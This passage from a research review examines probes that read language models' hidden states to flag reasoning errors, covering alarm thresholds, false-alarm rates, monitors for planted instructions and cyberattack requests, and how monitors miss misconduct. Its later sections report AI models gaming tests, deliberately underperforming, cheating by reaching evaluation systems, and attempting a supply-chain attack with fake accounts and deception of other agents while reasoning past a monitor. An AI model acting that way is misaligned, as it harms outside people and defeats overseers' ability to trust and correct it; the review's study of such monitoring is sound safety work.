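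This asymmetry suggests that confidence comes first and influences the decision to continue. Logit lens results support this. In one model, the confidence direction favoured words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other, while the commitment direction favoured "However", "But" and the marker that ends the reasoning. The commitment direction therefore probably acts closer to the choice of the next word. Part of the asymmetry could come from the method, though. The researchers extracted the confidence direction at the end of the rating request, where they also measured stated confidence, but extracted the commitment direction at the proposal itself.

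Steering continuously after a proposal also changed how long the models reasoned. Increasing confidence led to about four fewer proposals and 1,300 fewer tokens, while decreasing it led to about five more proposals and 2,500 more tokens, with little change in accuracy. But raising confidence from the start cut one model's accuracy on competition problems from 80.8% to 75.8%, perhaps because the model no longer backtracked where it needed to.

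### Confidence that follows commitment instead of correctness

The main doubt about the confidence account is that these signals may track only the model's commitment to its answer rather than errors. In the two models trained with reinforcement learning, the confidence direction correlated with commitment even in traces that ended in a wrong answer (0.36 and 0.58). A confidently wrong model would therefore stop without triggering an alarm. In the distilled model, the direction did not correlate with commitment unless the researchers steered with it, so models may not always use the direction the way steering suggests. In some traces, the model also gave up and settled for an answer it was unsure of.

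Studies of abstention, where a model may decline to answer, support the same conclusion. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that interventions on internal confidence changed how often models abstained. It also found that a second, partly independent signal contributed to the decision, and that this signal predicted abstention even though it predicted correctness less accurately. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found what its title states. On one set of factual questions, GPT-4o abstained after 85% of its wrong answers and 65% of its right ones, while Gemma 4 31B abstained after 17% of its wrong answers and 14% of its right ones.

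Stated confidence is also a poor guide to correctness in general. In the 54 models tested by Hou and colleagues, it separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.573, compared with 0.714 for people on the same questions. In the 41 models with enough questions for the comparison, the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answers reached 0.763. On simple choices like these, an overseer would do better to read the output probabilities than to ask the model how confident it is, and might not need a probe.

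### Brain and model compared

A similarity is functional if the signal does the same job in both systems, and verbal if researchers merely use the same word for it. The table applies this test to the best model evidence on each point.

| Point of comparison | Brain | Language model | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | ERN within about 100 ms of a wrong response, usually before the correction | A judgement at the end of the answer, before any request to check it | Functional for the order of events, verbal for speed |
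| Independence from report | ERN also follows errors that people don't report | The newline signal closely matches the model's later verdict | Weak for the ERN, functional for the Pe |
| Generality | ERN in many different tasks | Similar confidence directions across maths, science and general knowledge | Functional |
| Effect on later behaviour | ERN too late to start the fastest corrections | Steering confidence changes backtracking | Functional for confidence, not for the ERN |
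| Role in learning | Proposed teaching signal for later choices | No lasting learning while the model runs | Verbal |

The match in timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can't use the whole answer until the answer ends, so any judgement of the complete answer has to appear then or later. The similarity in speed is only in the wording, since a model has no movement under way to interrupt.

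The comparison with the ERN is weakest on whether the signal is independent of what the subject reports. In Gemma, the newline probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly the model favoured "correct" or "incorrect" when asked. A signal that predicts the model's verdict this closely is more like the Pe than the ERN, although the evidence from models concerns only what they report, not awareness.

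Models also have limited access to some of their internal states. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues showed models example questions, each labelled low, medium or high for how dominant its answer was in the model's own hidden states, and asked them to label new questions. Llama and Gemma were right 42% to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and each predicted its own states better than the other model's. A monitor that reads hidden states directly could therefore detect things that the model can't report.

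The evidence that confidence directions generalize is also limited. Cheng and colleagues extracted them from five sets of questions and found that they were very similar to one another (cosine similarity of at least 0.85), but all the questions had definite answers. No comparable result exists yet for long tasks in which an agent acts on files or websites, where there may be no single answer to be confident about.

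The confidence account fits best around answers, where intervening on confidence changes what the model does next. The value account has some support for the steps between answers, but a number that predicts δ resembles a "dopamine neuron" only in name until someone shows that the model learns from it. The conflict account has the least support in reasoning models, largely because researchers have not measured competition between answers when those models backtrack.

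### An experiment to separate the accounts

The accounts are hard to tell apart because an ordinary error usually creates conflict, lowers the chance of success and is also false. A decisive experiment would need steps where only one of these is true. The number puzzle that Nwadike and colleagues used would suit such an experiment, because a computer can check the arithmetic of every move and whether the target is still reachable.

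Researchers would collect many solutions from one reasoning model and select three kinds of step. They would compare each kind with a baseline of sound steps that have no serious alternative.

| Step | Conflict signal | Value signal | Confidence signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good move chosen over an equally good one | Responds | No response | No response |
| Correct arithmetic that puts the target out of reach | No response | Responds | No response |
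| An impossible result in a side calculation that the solution does not use | No response | No response | Responds |

The last row needs care, because a simple arithmetic error would bring the right answer to mind and so create conflict. The hidden-target experiment avoided this by letting people recognise their errors without knowing the right response. An equivalent here would be 7,919 × 6,733 = 53,318,640. Two odd numbers can't have an even product, so the model could recognise that the result is wrong without having a particular alternative. Researchers could insert such errors if the model did not make enough of them itself.

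The researchers would also have to check that each step does what the table assumes. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) offers a method that samples many continuations from one point in the reasoning to estimate the success rate and how widely the final answers vary. It then adds a short cue at the same point and repeats the measurement, so any difference comes from the cue and not from a different line of reasoning. To measure conflict, the researchers would compare the probabilities of the two leading moves just before the model chose.

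The test would use existing signals, such as the newline probe, the confidence direction and the dopamine probe. The researchers would have to train them on other material and then leave them unchanged, because a probe trained on the three kinds of step would simply learn to tell those steps apart. Comparing steps within the same puzzle would keep differences in puzzle difficulty from affecting the result.

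A missing response would be informative only if the model could detect that a move had put the target out of reach. Otherwise, no value signal should respond, whichever account is right. The researchers could restrict that test to puzzles in which the model, when asked separately, classifies the target as unreachable. They could then weaken each signal and see whether backtracking becomes rarer after one kind of step but not the others.

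A signal that responded only to impossible results would be a good candidate for an error monitor. If it responded only to dead ends, an overseer could use it to decide when to restart an attempt, but it would miss false statements that do not affect the answer. A signal that responded to both, and also whenever the model had two good moves to choose from, would raise false alarms at those choices.

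## Turning a probe score into an alarm

A signal that responds to the right steps still needs a rule for when to act on it and a response that does more good than harm. Engineers have worked on both problems with human error signals, in systems that correct a machine's mistakes using the EEG of a person watching it. The person's brain responds to seeing an error rather than making one, about 250 ms after the error appears, much as it responds to negative feedback. Research on the ERN usually averages many trials, but a correction system has to decide from a single trial.

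### Brain signals that correct a machine

The clearest benefit comes from a device that lets people spell without moving. *Online detection of error-related potentials boosts the performance of mental typewriters* (Schmidt, Blankertz and Treder, 2012) tested it on 11 volunteers. Letters flashed on a screen, first in groups of five and then one at a time. Each volunteer focused on the letter they wanted, and a computer guessed the choice from their EEG and displayed its guess. If the EEG then showed an error response, the computer cancelled the guess and repeated the step.

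The error detector classified 89.1% of guesses correctly, with an AUROC of 0.90. Average speed rose from 1.7 to 2.2 characters per minute. Schmidt and colleagues report a 49% gain, which seems to be the average of each person's percentage gain. If so, the people who started slowest raise it considerably.

Error detection more than doubled spelling speed when about 65% of the computer's guesses were right. When more than 95% were right, people spelled faster without it, because there were few errors to catch and each false alarm forced them to repeat a correct choice. The researchers had set the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%, but the rate approached 10% in two participants.

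The detector that reached the AUROC of 0.90 was trained on the spelling device's own errors. Another detector, trained on planted errors in a similar task where people chose letters by pressing a key, reached only 0.79 despite having slightly more training examples. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the result is another reason to train an error monitor on natural errors from the system it will monitor.

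Correcting a robot has proved harder. *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, by Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues, describes an experiment in which a robot arm started towards one of two objects while a person who knew the right one watched. If a classifier detected an error response in 800 ms of the person's EEG, the robot switched to the other object. In a later analysis of recordings from four people, the classifier was right on 64% of trials, compared with 56% expected by chance.

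The robot's first choice was right on about 70% of trials. With only two objects, a robot that follows the classifier ends up at the right one exactly when the classifier is right, so following a classifier with 64% accuracy would be worse than ignoring the person. The accuracy is this low partly because the researchers set the threshold to favour catching errors, since a missed error could injure someone.

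When the robot wrongly abandoned the right object, the person's brain produced a second error response, about twice as large as the first. The later analysis classified this response with 87% accuracy, compared with 58% by chance. The robot did not yet act on the second response, but the result suggests that a system can sometimes detect a bad intervention more easily than the original error.

*Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) reviewed 13 laboratory studies of this kind. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%, and individual studies found that boredom and high mental workload weakened the signal. In most of the studies, the researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes on 20% to 35% of trials. Such frequent errors make a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be with a robot that rarely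 fails.

### From hidden state to action

A monitor for a language model works in four stages:

1. A probe scores the hidden states at a chosen layer, usually at every token or at the end of each step.
2. A rule combines the scores so far into a single score.
3. The monitor compares that score with a threshold.
4. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system logs the event, resamples the step, pauses the model or calls a person.

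The rule for combining scores matters most in long texts. Suppose a probe scores ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token text at 5 and every other token at −1. The average is −0.94, almost the same as for a text with nothing wrong. A rule that takes the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens gives 5 instead. But a longer text has more runs of ten tokens that could score high by chance.

The alarm threshold should depend on how much harm a missed error or a false alarm would do. Missing a robot's error can lead to an injury, whereas a false alarm in a spelling device only wastes a few seconds. In a service that handles millions of harmless requests, even a low false-positive rate can inconvenience many people.

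### How often an alarm is right

If 5% of chunks are positive, only about one alarm in three from the best backtracking probe described earlier would be right. The probe caught 47% of cases at a false-positive rate of 5%, so 1,000 chunks divide up as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 23.5 | 26.5 | 50 |
| Negative | 47.5 | 902.5 | 950 |

That makes 23.5 correct alarms out of 71. The general formula is:

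share of alarms that are right = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of positive chunks, T is the true-positive rate and F is the false-positive rate. The same probe's alarms would be correct 80% of the time if 30% of chunks were positive, as in many of the robot experiments, but only 9% of the time if 1% were. If 5% were positive, F would have to fall to about 2.5%, with T unchanged, for half the alarms to be correct.

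A monitor that checks every step also has many chances to raise a false alarm on the same piece of work. If each step has a false-positive rate p and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n harmless steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Gao works this out for a rate of 5% per step:

| Harmless steps | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm | 5.0% | 22.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |

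To keep the chance of at least one false alarm at 5% over 20 independent steps, the rate per step would have to be about 0.26%. Real steps are rarely independent, so the rate per step doesn't determine how often a monitor will interrupt a whole task. With a 5% rate per step, the chance of at least one false alarm over ten steps could range from 5%, if false alarms always occurred together in the same traces, to 50%, if no trace had more than one.

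A more direct method is to take the highest score from each of many harmless traces and set the threshold so that few of these maxima exceed it. Gao shows how many traces this requires. The highest threshold this method can set is the largest of the maxima. For a target false-positive rate of 5%, that threshold is too low only if every trace in the sample scored below the level that 5% of harmless traces exceed. The chance of that is 0.95ᵐ for m independent traces, so keeping it below 5% takes at least 59 traces. A target rate of 10% takes 29, and by the same formula 1% takes 299.

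These are minimum numbers for controlling false alarms. They do not guarantee that the threshold will catch anything.

### An audit of four monitors

Gao applied this method to monitors for four targets. Each monitor combined hidden states with information from the text. Gao chose the thresholds on one set of cases and tested them on another. The table gives the share of positives caught at thresholds meant to allow false-positive rates of 5% and 10%.

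| Target | AUROC | Caught at 5% | Caught at 10% | Actual false-positive rate at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A high-stakes request | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| A coming refusal | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| An agent about to follow planted instructions | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20.0% |
| A web agent about to fail its task | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | |

The first two monitors were useful, although neither caught 80% of the positives, the minimum Gao had set. At the 5% threshold, they caught 26 and 11 percentage points more of the positives than text-only monitors did. However, the text-only monitor for high-stakes requests was simple, so a stronger one might have narrowed the 26-point gap.

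The third target comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent reads tool output, such as a message, that contains an attacker's instructions. Before the agent's next action, the monitor had to predict whether the agent would follow them. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if the monitor flagged any of the harmless runs.

Another probe, which averaged hidden states over the whole request, ranked individual attempts with an AUROC of 0.92. Yet at the 5% threshold it caught none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt. These two results are not quite comparable, because the AUROC is for single attempts and the detection rate is for groups of up to ten. But the main monitors, which Gao had chosen in advance, had AUROCs of about 0.80 when scored by case, and they also caught only one or two of the 38 cases.

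Thresholds meant to allow 10% false alarms produced about twice that rate. The main probe on hidden states flagged 14 of 75 cases with a harmless attempt (18.7%), and the combined monitor flagged 15 (20.0%). If the test cases had resembled those used to set the threshold, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been about 0.2%. The text-only monitor also reached 20.0%, so the cause was probably a change in the cases rather than a weakness peculiar to hidden states. The sample was small, and its 38 positive cases fell short of the 40 that Gao had required in advance.

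Failure at a task is the target closest to a reasoning error, but Gao had only 23 independent harmless groups of web tasks to set the threshold. That was too few even for a 10% false-alarm rate, so the monitor raised no alarms. The audit therefore doesn't show how well an alarm for task failure would work.

A developer who selects probes by AUROC can also choose the wrong one. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained a probe to rank well only where false-positive rates are low. Its AUROC was 0.918, compared with 0.934 for the original probe, but at the 10% threshold it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78% and raised fewer false alarms. A version designed for the 5% threshold did worse than the original, so this kind of training does not reliably help.

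### Long inputs and changed data

Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind faced similar problems when they developed probes that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). When choosing thresholds, they gave a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. Google used their findings to deploy probes in Gemini.

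Most of the probes were trained on short inputs, since training on long ones cost 22 times as much. They were then tested on very long inputs, some close to a million tokens, in which computer code surrounded a request.

| Monitor | Attacks missed in long inputs | False alarms on ordinary long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% |
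| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% |

An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token. Averaging over the whole input missed most attacks because a short request hardly affected the score of a huge input, while using only the highest-scoring tokens falsely flagged almost half of the harmless inputs. Averaging over a short window avoided both problems. An error monitor could similarly miss a single wrong multiplication, because it takes up very little of a long chain of thought.

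The windowed probe performed worse under other changes. It missed 8.6% of short, direct attack requests, but 26% of attacks that emerged over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had disguised in a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the disguised ones.

Kramár and colleagues combined a probe with a language model. They used the probe's score to decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones to Gemini 2.5 Flash. With about 8% of cases sent on, the weighted error was lower than for either monitor alone, although the uncertainty ranges were wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, so most of the expense comes from the cases sent on.

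Kramár and colleagues applied these probes only to what users sent to the model. They did not study whether a probe could flag the model's output while the model was still generating it, as an error monitor would have to.

### When the model changes

A threshold can also fail when the developer updates the model. In the earlier example of ten scored steps, a threshold of 0.55 caught three of the four errors and flagged one of the six sound steps. If an update raised every score by 0.1, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, and the monitor would still catch three errors. But it would flag two sound steps, doubling the false-positive rate.

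Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this with probes for harmful prompts. They set thresholds to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then applied the same probes and thresholds to updated versions of the models. In 10 of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who checked only the AUROC would have missed these increases.

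One update to Mistral-7B-Instruct had the opposite effect. The false-positive rate fell to about a twentieth of its original level, but the share of harmful prompts caught also fell, from 74% to 37%. An overseer could easily mistake the drop in alarms for an improvement.

Eight of the ten large increases came from a set of nine comparisons, most of which paired a base model with its instruction-tuned version. That is a bigger change than many updates. In a second set of nine, most of which involved models already tuned to follow instructions, the rate at least doubled in two comparisons and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also formatted the prompts differently in the two sets, so the size of the update may not explain the whole difference.

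The developer can fix this simply by keeping a collection of harmless prompts, scoring them again with the updated model and setting a new threshold. In the first set of comparisons, this returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. To measure how many harmful prompts the monitor still catches, the developer also needs labelled examples. An error monitor would need a collection of reasoning traces known to be sound instead of harmless prompts, but an updated model may reason in a different style, so the developer might have to collect new traces.

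Moving a probe to a different model is harder, because the numbers in the two models' hidden states don't correspond. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid this problem by using each case's similarity to a fixed set of several hundred examples. A probe trained on those similarities can run on any model that has processed the same examples, without new labels.

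On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of the original probes' AUROC above chance, so an AUROC of 0.90 would typically stay at or above 0.84. But results varied by dataset. When probes predicted the right answer to two-choice questions, AUROC barely changed on one dataset (0.962 to 0.959) but fell from 0.891 to 0.725 on another. A transferred probe also needs a new threshold, since a score that is unusual in one model may be common in another.

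Bakker and Louizos also tested probes that use the first 128 tokens of a solution to predict whether a maths answer will be right. Their type of probe reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the model it was trained on. This task is closer to error monitoring than detecting harmful prompts is, but a prediction made that early may mainly reflect how hard the problem is.

### Stopping the model in time

Acting on a probe's score requires the software that runs the model to let the probe read the hidden states and interrupt the model. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes a company's open-source library that can run probes in two ways. An inline probe runs before the model writes its next token and can stop the model. An asynchronous probe works on copies of the hidden states, so it usually doesn't slow the model down, but it can't stop the model.

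An asynchronous probe can fall behind the model. In one test, the probe took 100 ms for each hidden state, about twice as long as the model took to write a token. It skipped about half of the hidden states when set never to delay the model, and slowed the model to about half speed when set to skip none. An inline probe can run out of time, so the operator decides in advance whether the model then continues unchecked or stops.

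An alarm doesn't always stop the model immediately. In vLLM, which serves many users' requests together, the model writes at least one more token after the alarm, and waiting for a slow probe delays the other requests too. In the pens example, an alarm at "170" would still come well before "Wait".

Eight small neural-network probes running inline added 1.28 ms to the roughly 47 ms that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took per token on a laptop processor. Tokens take much less time on the graphics processors that run large models, so the same delay would be a larger share of the time per token, but Khatri reports no measurements on that hardware. The library can intervene only by aborting the request, and Khatri warns that a probe should never be the only safety control.

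### What each monitor detects

Most of the experience with live monitoring comes from detecting misuse or risky inputs, not reasoning errors.

| Source | Misuse, risky inputs or unsafe behaviour | Errors or task failure |
|---|---|---|
| Gao | High-stakes requests, planted instructions | Failure of a web task, with no usable threshold |
| Kramár and colleagues | Requests for help with cyberattacks | None |
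| Shire and Kim | Harmful prompts | None |
| Bakker and Louizos | Unsafe responses | Right or wrong answers in trivia and maths |
| Khatri | Toxic comments, as a demonstration | None |

Gao's refusal monitor fits neither column. The false-alarm calculation applies whatever a monitor is meant to detect, and an error monitor would also have to handle long texts and model updates. But the refusal monitor's detection rates don't carry over to errors, because a request for help with a cyberattack usually contains recognisable content, whereas a wrong product in a multiplication can look exactly like a right one.

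### Which responses help

Logging is the safest response because a false alarm doesn't change the model's output, but someone has to spend time reading the log. At the rates calculated above, a reviewer would read three flagged chunks for every real case they found, and would miss at least half of the real cases.

Retrying a step can make things worse. Suppose the 50 positive chunks in the earlier calculation were errors, and that a retry corrects a share c of the errors it is applied to and spoils a share s of the sound steps. The monitor would raise 23.5 true alarms and 47.5 false ones, so retrying helps only if:

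23.5c > 47.5s

The retry must therefore be about twice as likely to fix an error as to spoil a correct step. Theron's experiments with misplaced doubt showed that this harm can be substantial. The arithmetic detector's retries avoided it but fixed few errors.

Interventions can do harm even when the monitor is accurate. Gao cites work by Vasudev and colleagues in which a critic predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94, but intervening on its predictions could still lower the agents' success rate.

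The spelling device is good evidence that cancelling and repeating can work, but the conditions were favourable. The computer often chose the wrong letter, a repeat took only seconds, and the new attempt used fresh EEG from a person who knew the right letter. A reasoning model usually has no new information when it retries a step. The nearest success in models came from using the "dopamine" probe to choose among candidate paragraphs, which raised accuracy on maths problems. That method needs no threshold or alarm because it generates extra candidates at every paragraph, but this takes much more computation than retrying only the suspicious steps.

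Passing uncertain cases to a stronger monitor has the best support from a production setting, although Kramár and colleagues showed that it reduced classification mistakes, not that it improved outcomes for users. The equivalent for reasoning would be to have a stronger model check each flagged step. This avoids some of the harm of automatic retries because the checker can dismiss a false alarm before anyone changes the reasoning.

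Khatri's library shows that pausing or stopping the model is technically possible. Stopping prevents harm if the next action would be hard to undo, such as deleting files, but in a maths problem it only saves computation unless someone or something then finds a better answer.

Some robot experiments hand control to a person after detecting an error response. In *Online asynchronous decoding of error-related potentials during the continuous control*, participants steered a robot arm that sometimes stopped following their commands, and they regained control when a detector picked up their error response. In a system described by Achanccaray and colleagues, an error response let the supervisor choose the right target with a hand gesture. The robot reached 97.3% of the correct targets, but detection of the error response was only about 54% accurate in the two people tested, so the gestures probably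 account for most of the robot's success.

In both cases the person was already watching and knew what the robot should do. Someone responding to an alarm about a language model may have to read thousands of words of reasoning before they can judge it. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* describes how supervisors of automation become less vigilant, lose track of what the system is doing and rely too much on it when it seldom fails. If two alarms in three are false, supervisors may also start to dismiss alarms without checking.

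## Mistakes versus misconduct: what an error signal would miss

An error signal responds when a model falls short of its own aim, meaning the result its choices are directed towards, such as a high score on a test. Researchers infer this aim from behaviour, and the term doesn't imply awareness. An overseer also needs to know when the model has succeeded at the wrong aim, but even checking every alarm will miss these failures because they don't set one off.

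### Two aims, four combinations

The table gives an invented example of each combination.

| | The model achieves its aim | The model fails at its aim |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer wants the result | It fixes a bug, and the program passes its tests | It tries to do badly on a test of dangerous skills, but slips and gives a right answer |
| The overseer doesn't want the result | It deletes the test that the program keeps failing, and gets full marks | It tries to fix the bug but gets a sign wrong |

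A perfect error signal would respond only to the cases in the right-hand column. It would catch the wrong sign but miss the deleted test. It would also respond to the accidental right answer. An overseer would probably dismiss that alarm as false, even though it would be a clue that the model was trying to fail.

Attempts at misconduct can also fail. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a model given a cybersecurity task that a misconfiguration had made impossible. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert. An error signal might have responded because the model kept failing, but the response could have looked the same as its response to an honest failure.

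Suppose a monitor catches 70% of the actions that fail by the model's own aim and wrongly flags 5% of those that succeed. In 1,000 invented actions, it might raise these alarms:

| Kind of action | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 900 | 45 |
| Honest mistake | 60 | 42 |
| Failed misconduct | 10 | 7 |
| Successful misconduct | 30 | 1.5 |

The monitor catches about half of the 100 actions that the overseer would object to. But it flags successful misconduct only 5% of the time, which is its false-positive rate, so those alarms are accidental.

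### Errors that people make on purpose

Experiments suggest that the ERN does not occur after deliberate errors. Stemmer, Witzke and Schoenle (2001), in *Losing the error related negativity (ERN)*, recorded people's EEG during one task that produced genuine slips and another that required them to fake errors. The ERN appeared after the slips but not after the faked errors.

The comparator account predicts this because a faked error matches the intended response. The reward account predicts it too, because an error someone is supposed to make is no worse than expected. The result also fits the proposal by Pfister and colleagues that part of the ERN reflects cancelling a movement, since a person who presses the wrong key on purpose has no reason to cancel it.

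Imhof and Rüsseler mixed trials that called for deliberate errors with ordinary trials. The standing rule was to press the left key for a circle and the right key for a square. On a fifth of trials, the instruction was "Commit an error", so a circle called for the right key. Someone who pressed the left key out of habit on such a trial followed the standing rule but not the current instruction. Across the experiment, the wave was larger after failures to follow the current instruction than after successes, and the type of instruction made no significant difference.

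The "Commit an error" trials are weak evidence that the ERN follows the person's current aim. Participants averaged about seven usable errors on these trials, well below the 15 that Imhof and Rüsseler cite as a recommended minimum. Some also said they had treated the instruction as a reversed rule, so they may not have felt they were breaking a rule.

*Development of ERN together with an internal model of audio-motor associations* similarly attributes the ERN at least partly to a person's realisation that an action will not achieve its goal. This explanation did not hold for "errors" caused by unpredictable changes in the environment.

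The later error positivity (Pe) may reflect a broader evaluation. *Right but Still Lousy* (2025) used a task with several stages, whose overall outcome depended on every stage and became known only at the last. Even a correct final response produced an error signal when the overall outcome was bad. But the participants had still failed at the task they were trying to do, so this result doesn't suggest that the Pe would respond when someone succeeds at a forbidden task.

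### Lies and broken rules

Lying is a harder case, because even a successful lie can produce a wave much like the ERN. In *Cognitive processes during deception about attitudes revisited*, Scheuble and Beauducel (2020) asked 99 people whether they agreed with items on subjects such as veganism, and told them to answer honestly in one block and lie in another. Lies produced a larger negative wave than honest answers over the front and middle of the scalp, measured 10 to 80 ms after the key press.

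Researchers who study deception call this wave the medial frontal negativity. According to *The presentation order of cue and target matters in deception study*, it was first labelled the ERN. Scheuble and Beauducel attribute the larger wave during lies to conflict, since a liar has to hold back the truth while giving another answer. Lies about things people liked produced a larger wave than lies about things they disliked.

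Participants in that experiment lied because the researchers told them to. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The role of conflict processing mechanism in deception responses*, designed a task closer to real deception and also found a larger wave for lies, but Scheuble and Beauducel cite a study with the opposite result. Pfister, Wirth and colleagues (2016), in *The electrophysiological signature of deliberate rule violations*, found a different pattern from the one for lies when people deliberately broke a simple rule. A positive wave linked to evaluating the stimulus was later and weaker than usual, and a frontal positivity followed it.

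A conflict signal might therefore detect some deception that a pure error signal would miss. But it would also respond to honest answers that involve conflict, and it might be weakest when an overseer most needs it. *Smooth criminal* (Jusyte, Pfister and colleagues, 2017) reports that convicted rule-breakers showed reduced conflict when they deliberately broke rules. By analogy, a model rewarded for cheating during training might cheat with little internal conflict, though we can't infer this from experiments on people.

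### Whether an error probe would transfer

Goodfire's reward-hacking probes and Gao's separate monitors don't show how a probe trained on wrong answers responds to lies or successful hacks. A good score on errors is therefore no evidence that a probe detects misconduct.

A confidence probe could even do worse than chance at detecting misconduct, with an AUROC below 0.5. If a model has found a reliable way to cheat, the probe may indicate high confidence that the attempt will succeed, and so give the cheating a lower error score than an honest attempt at a hard problem.

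To test whether an error probe also detects misconduct, researchers could train it on verified reasoning errors, fix its weights and threshold, and apply it to honest and dishonest attempts at the same tasks. They would need to report results for successful and failed misconduct separately. Otherwise, the probe could appear to detect misconduct in general when it only detected cheating that went wrong.

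Labelling the cases would require care. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative write-up of a few days' work, describes runs that a grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model. After skimming the model's account of its work, peralice suspected that the grader was wrong. On a closer look, peralice found that the numbers the model claimed to use differed slightly from those in its code, and that the difference mattered. A reviewer who relied on the model's account would have labelled these runs as honest.

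### Knowing that an attack is harmful

An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows that a model can know an action is harmful and still take it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was taking a cybersecurity test with internet access and with its usual cyber safeguards off. It attempted a supply-chain attack (planting malicious code in software that others will use) on real people who had no part in the test. The model submitted the code to their project, created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. According to AISI (2026), the attempt caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

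In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation. On long tasks, the software has the model periodically summarise its work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it directly about the maintainer and what the test allowed.

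After about four additions, the model said more often than not, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But it continued the attack in every run observed, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section that said not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between their answers and their actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models.

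These models could produce the relevant judgement on request, but it did not reliably control their actions. The experiment doesn't show that the judgement was present in their hidden states during the attack, since the question itself may have prompted it. Järviniemi and colleagues examined written reasoning and answers, and the reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack, depending on the model. Even a probe trained to detect a judgement of harm might therefore have found nothing in many of the attack runs where the reasoning didn't mention it.

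An error probe could easily have responded at the wrong moments. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. They recorded how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when a model did not try, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
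| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

In one run, Mythos 5 gave up because it could not get an email address or a GitHub account. For the model, that was a setback, and a signal that tracks the chance of success should fall there. The same signal should rise when an attack is going well, so an alarm based on falls would be most likely to sound after the attack had stalled. (The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because its reasoning called the tool results fabricated in 89% of runs.)

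Mistakes did play a part in the incident. Mythos 5 often claimed that the maintainer was simulated, and gave bad reasons for it. One was that the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, but a human maintainer who uses such assistants would also have one. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers found favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning, though they acknowledge that their evidence about its cause is indirect.

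An error probe might respond to these false claims. But self-evaluation detects errors only to the extent that it is independent of the process that produced them, and here the model's drive to finish the task may have biased both the claims and its evaluation of them. A monitor that reads the reasoning can also be misled. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 in a similar incident, because the invalid reasoning would have made the model's actions seem justified.

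In other cases the false belief comes from outside the model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four such cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. An error probe may have little to detect when a model reasons correctly from false information in its prompt.

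### Models that suspect a test

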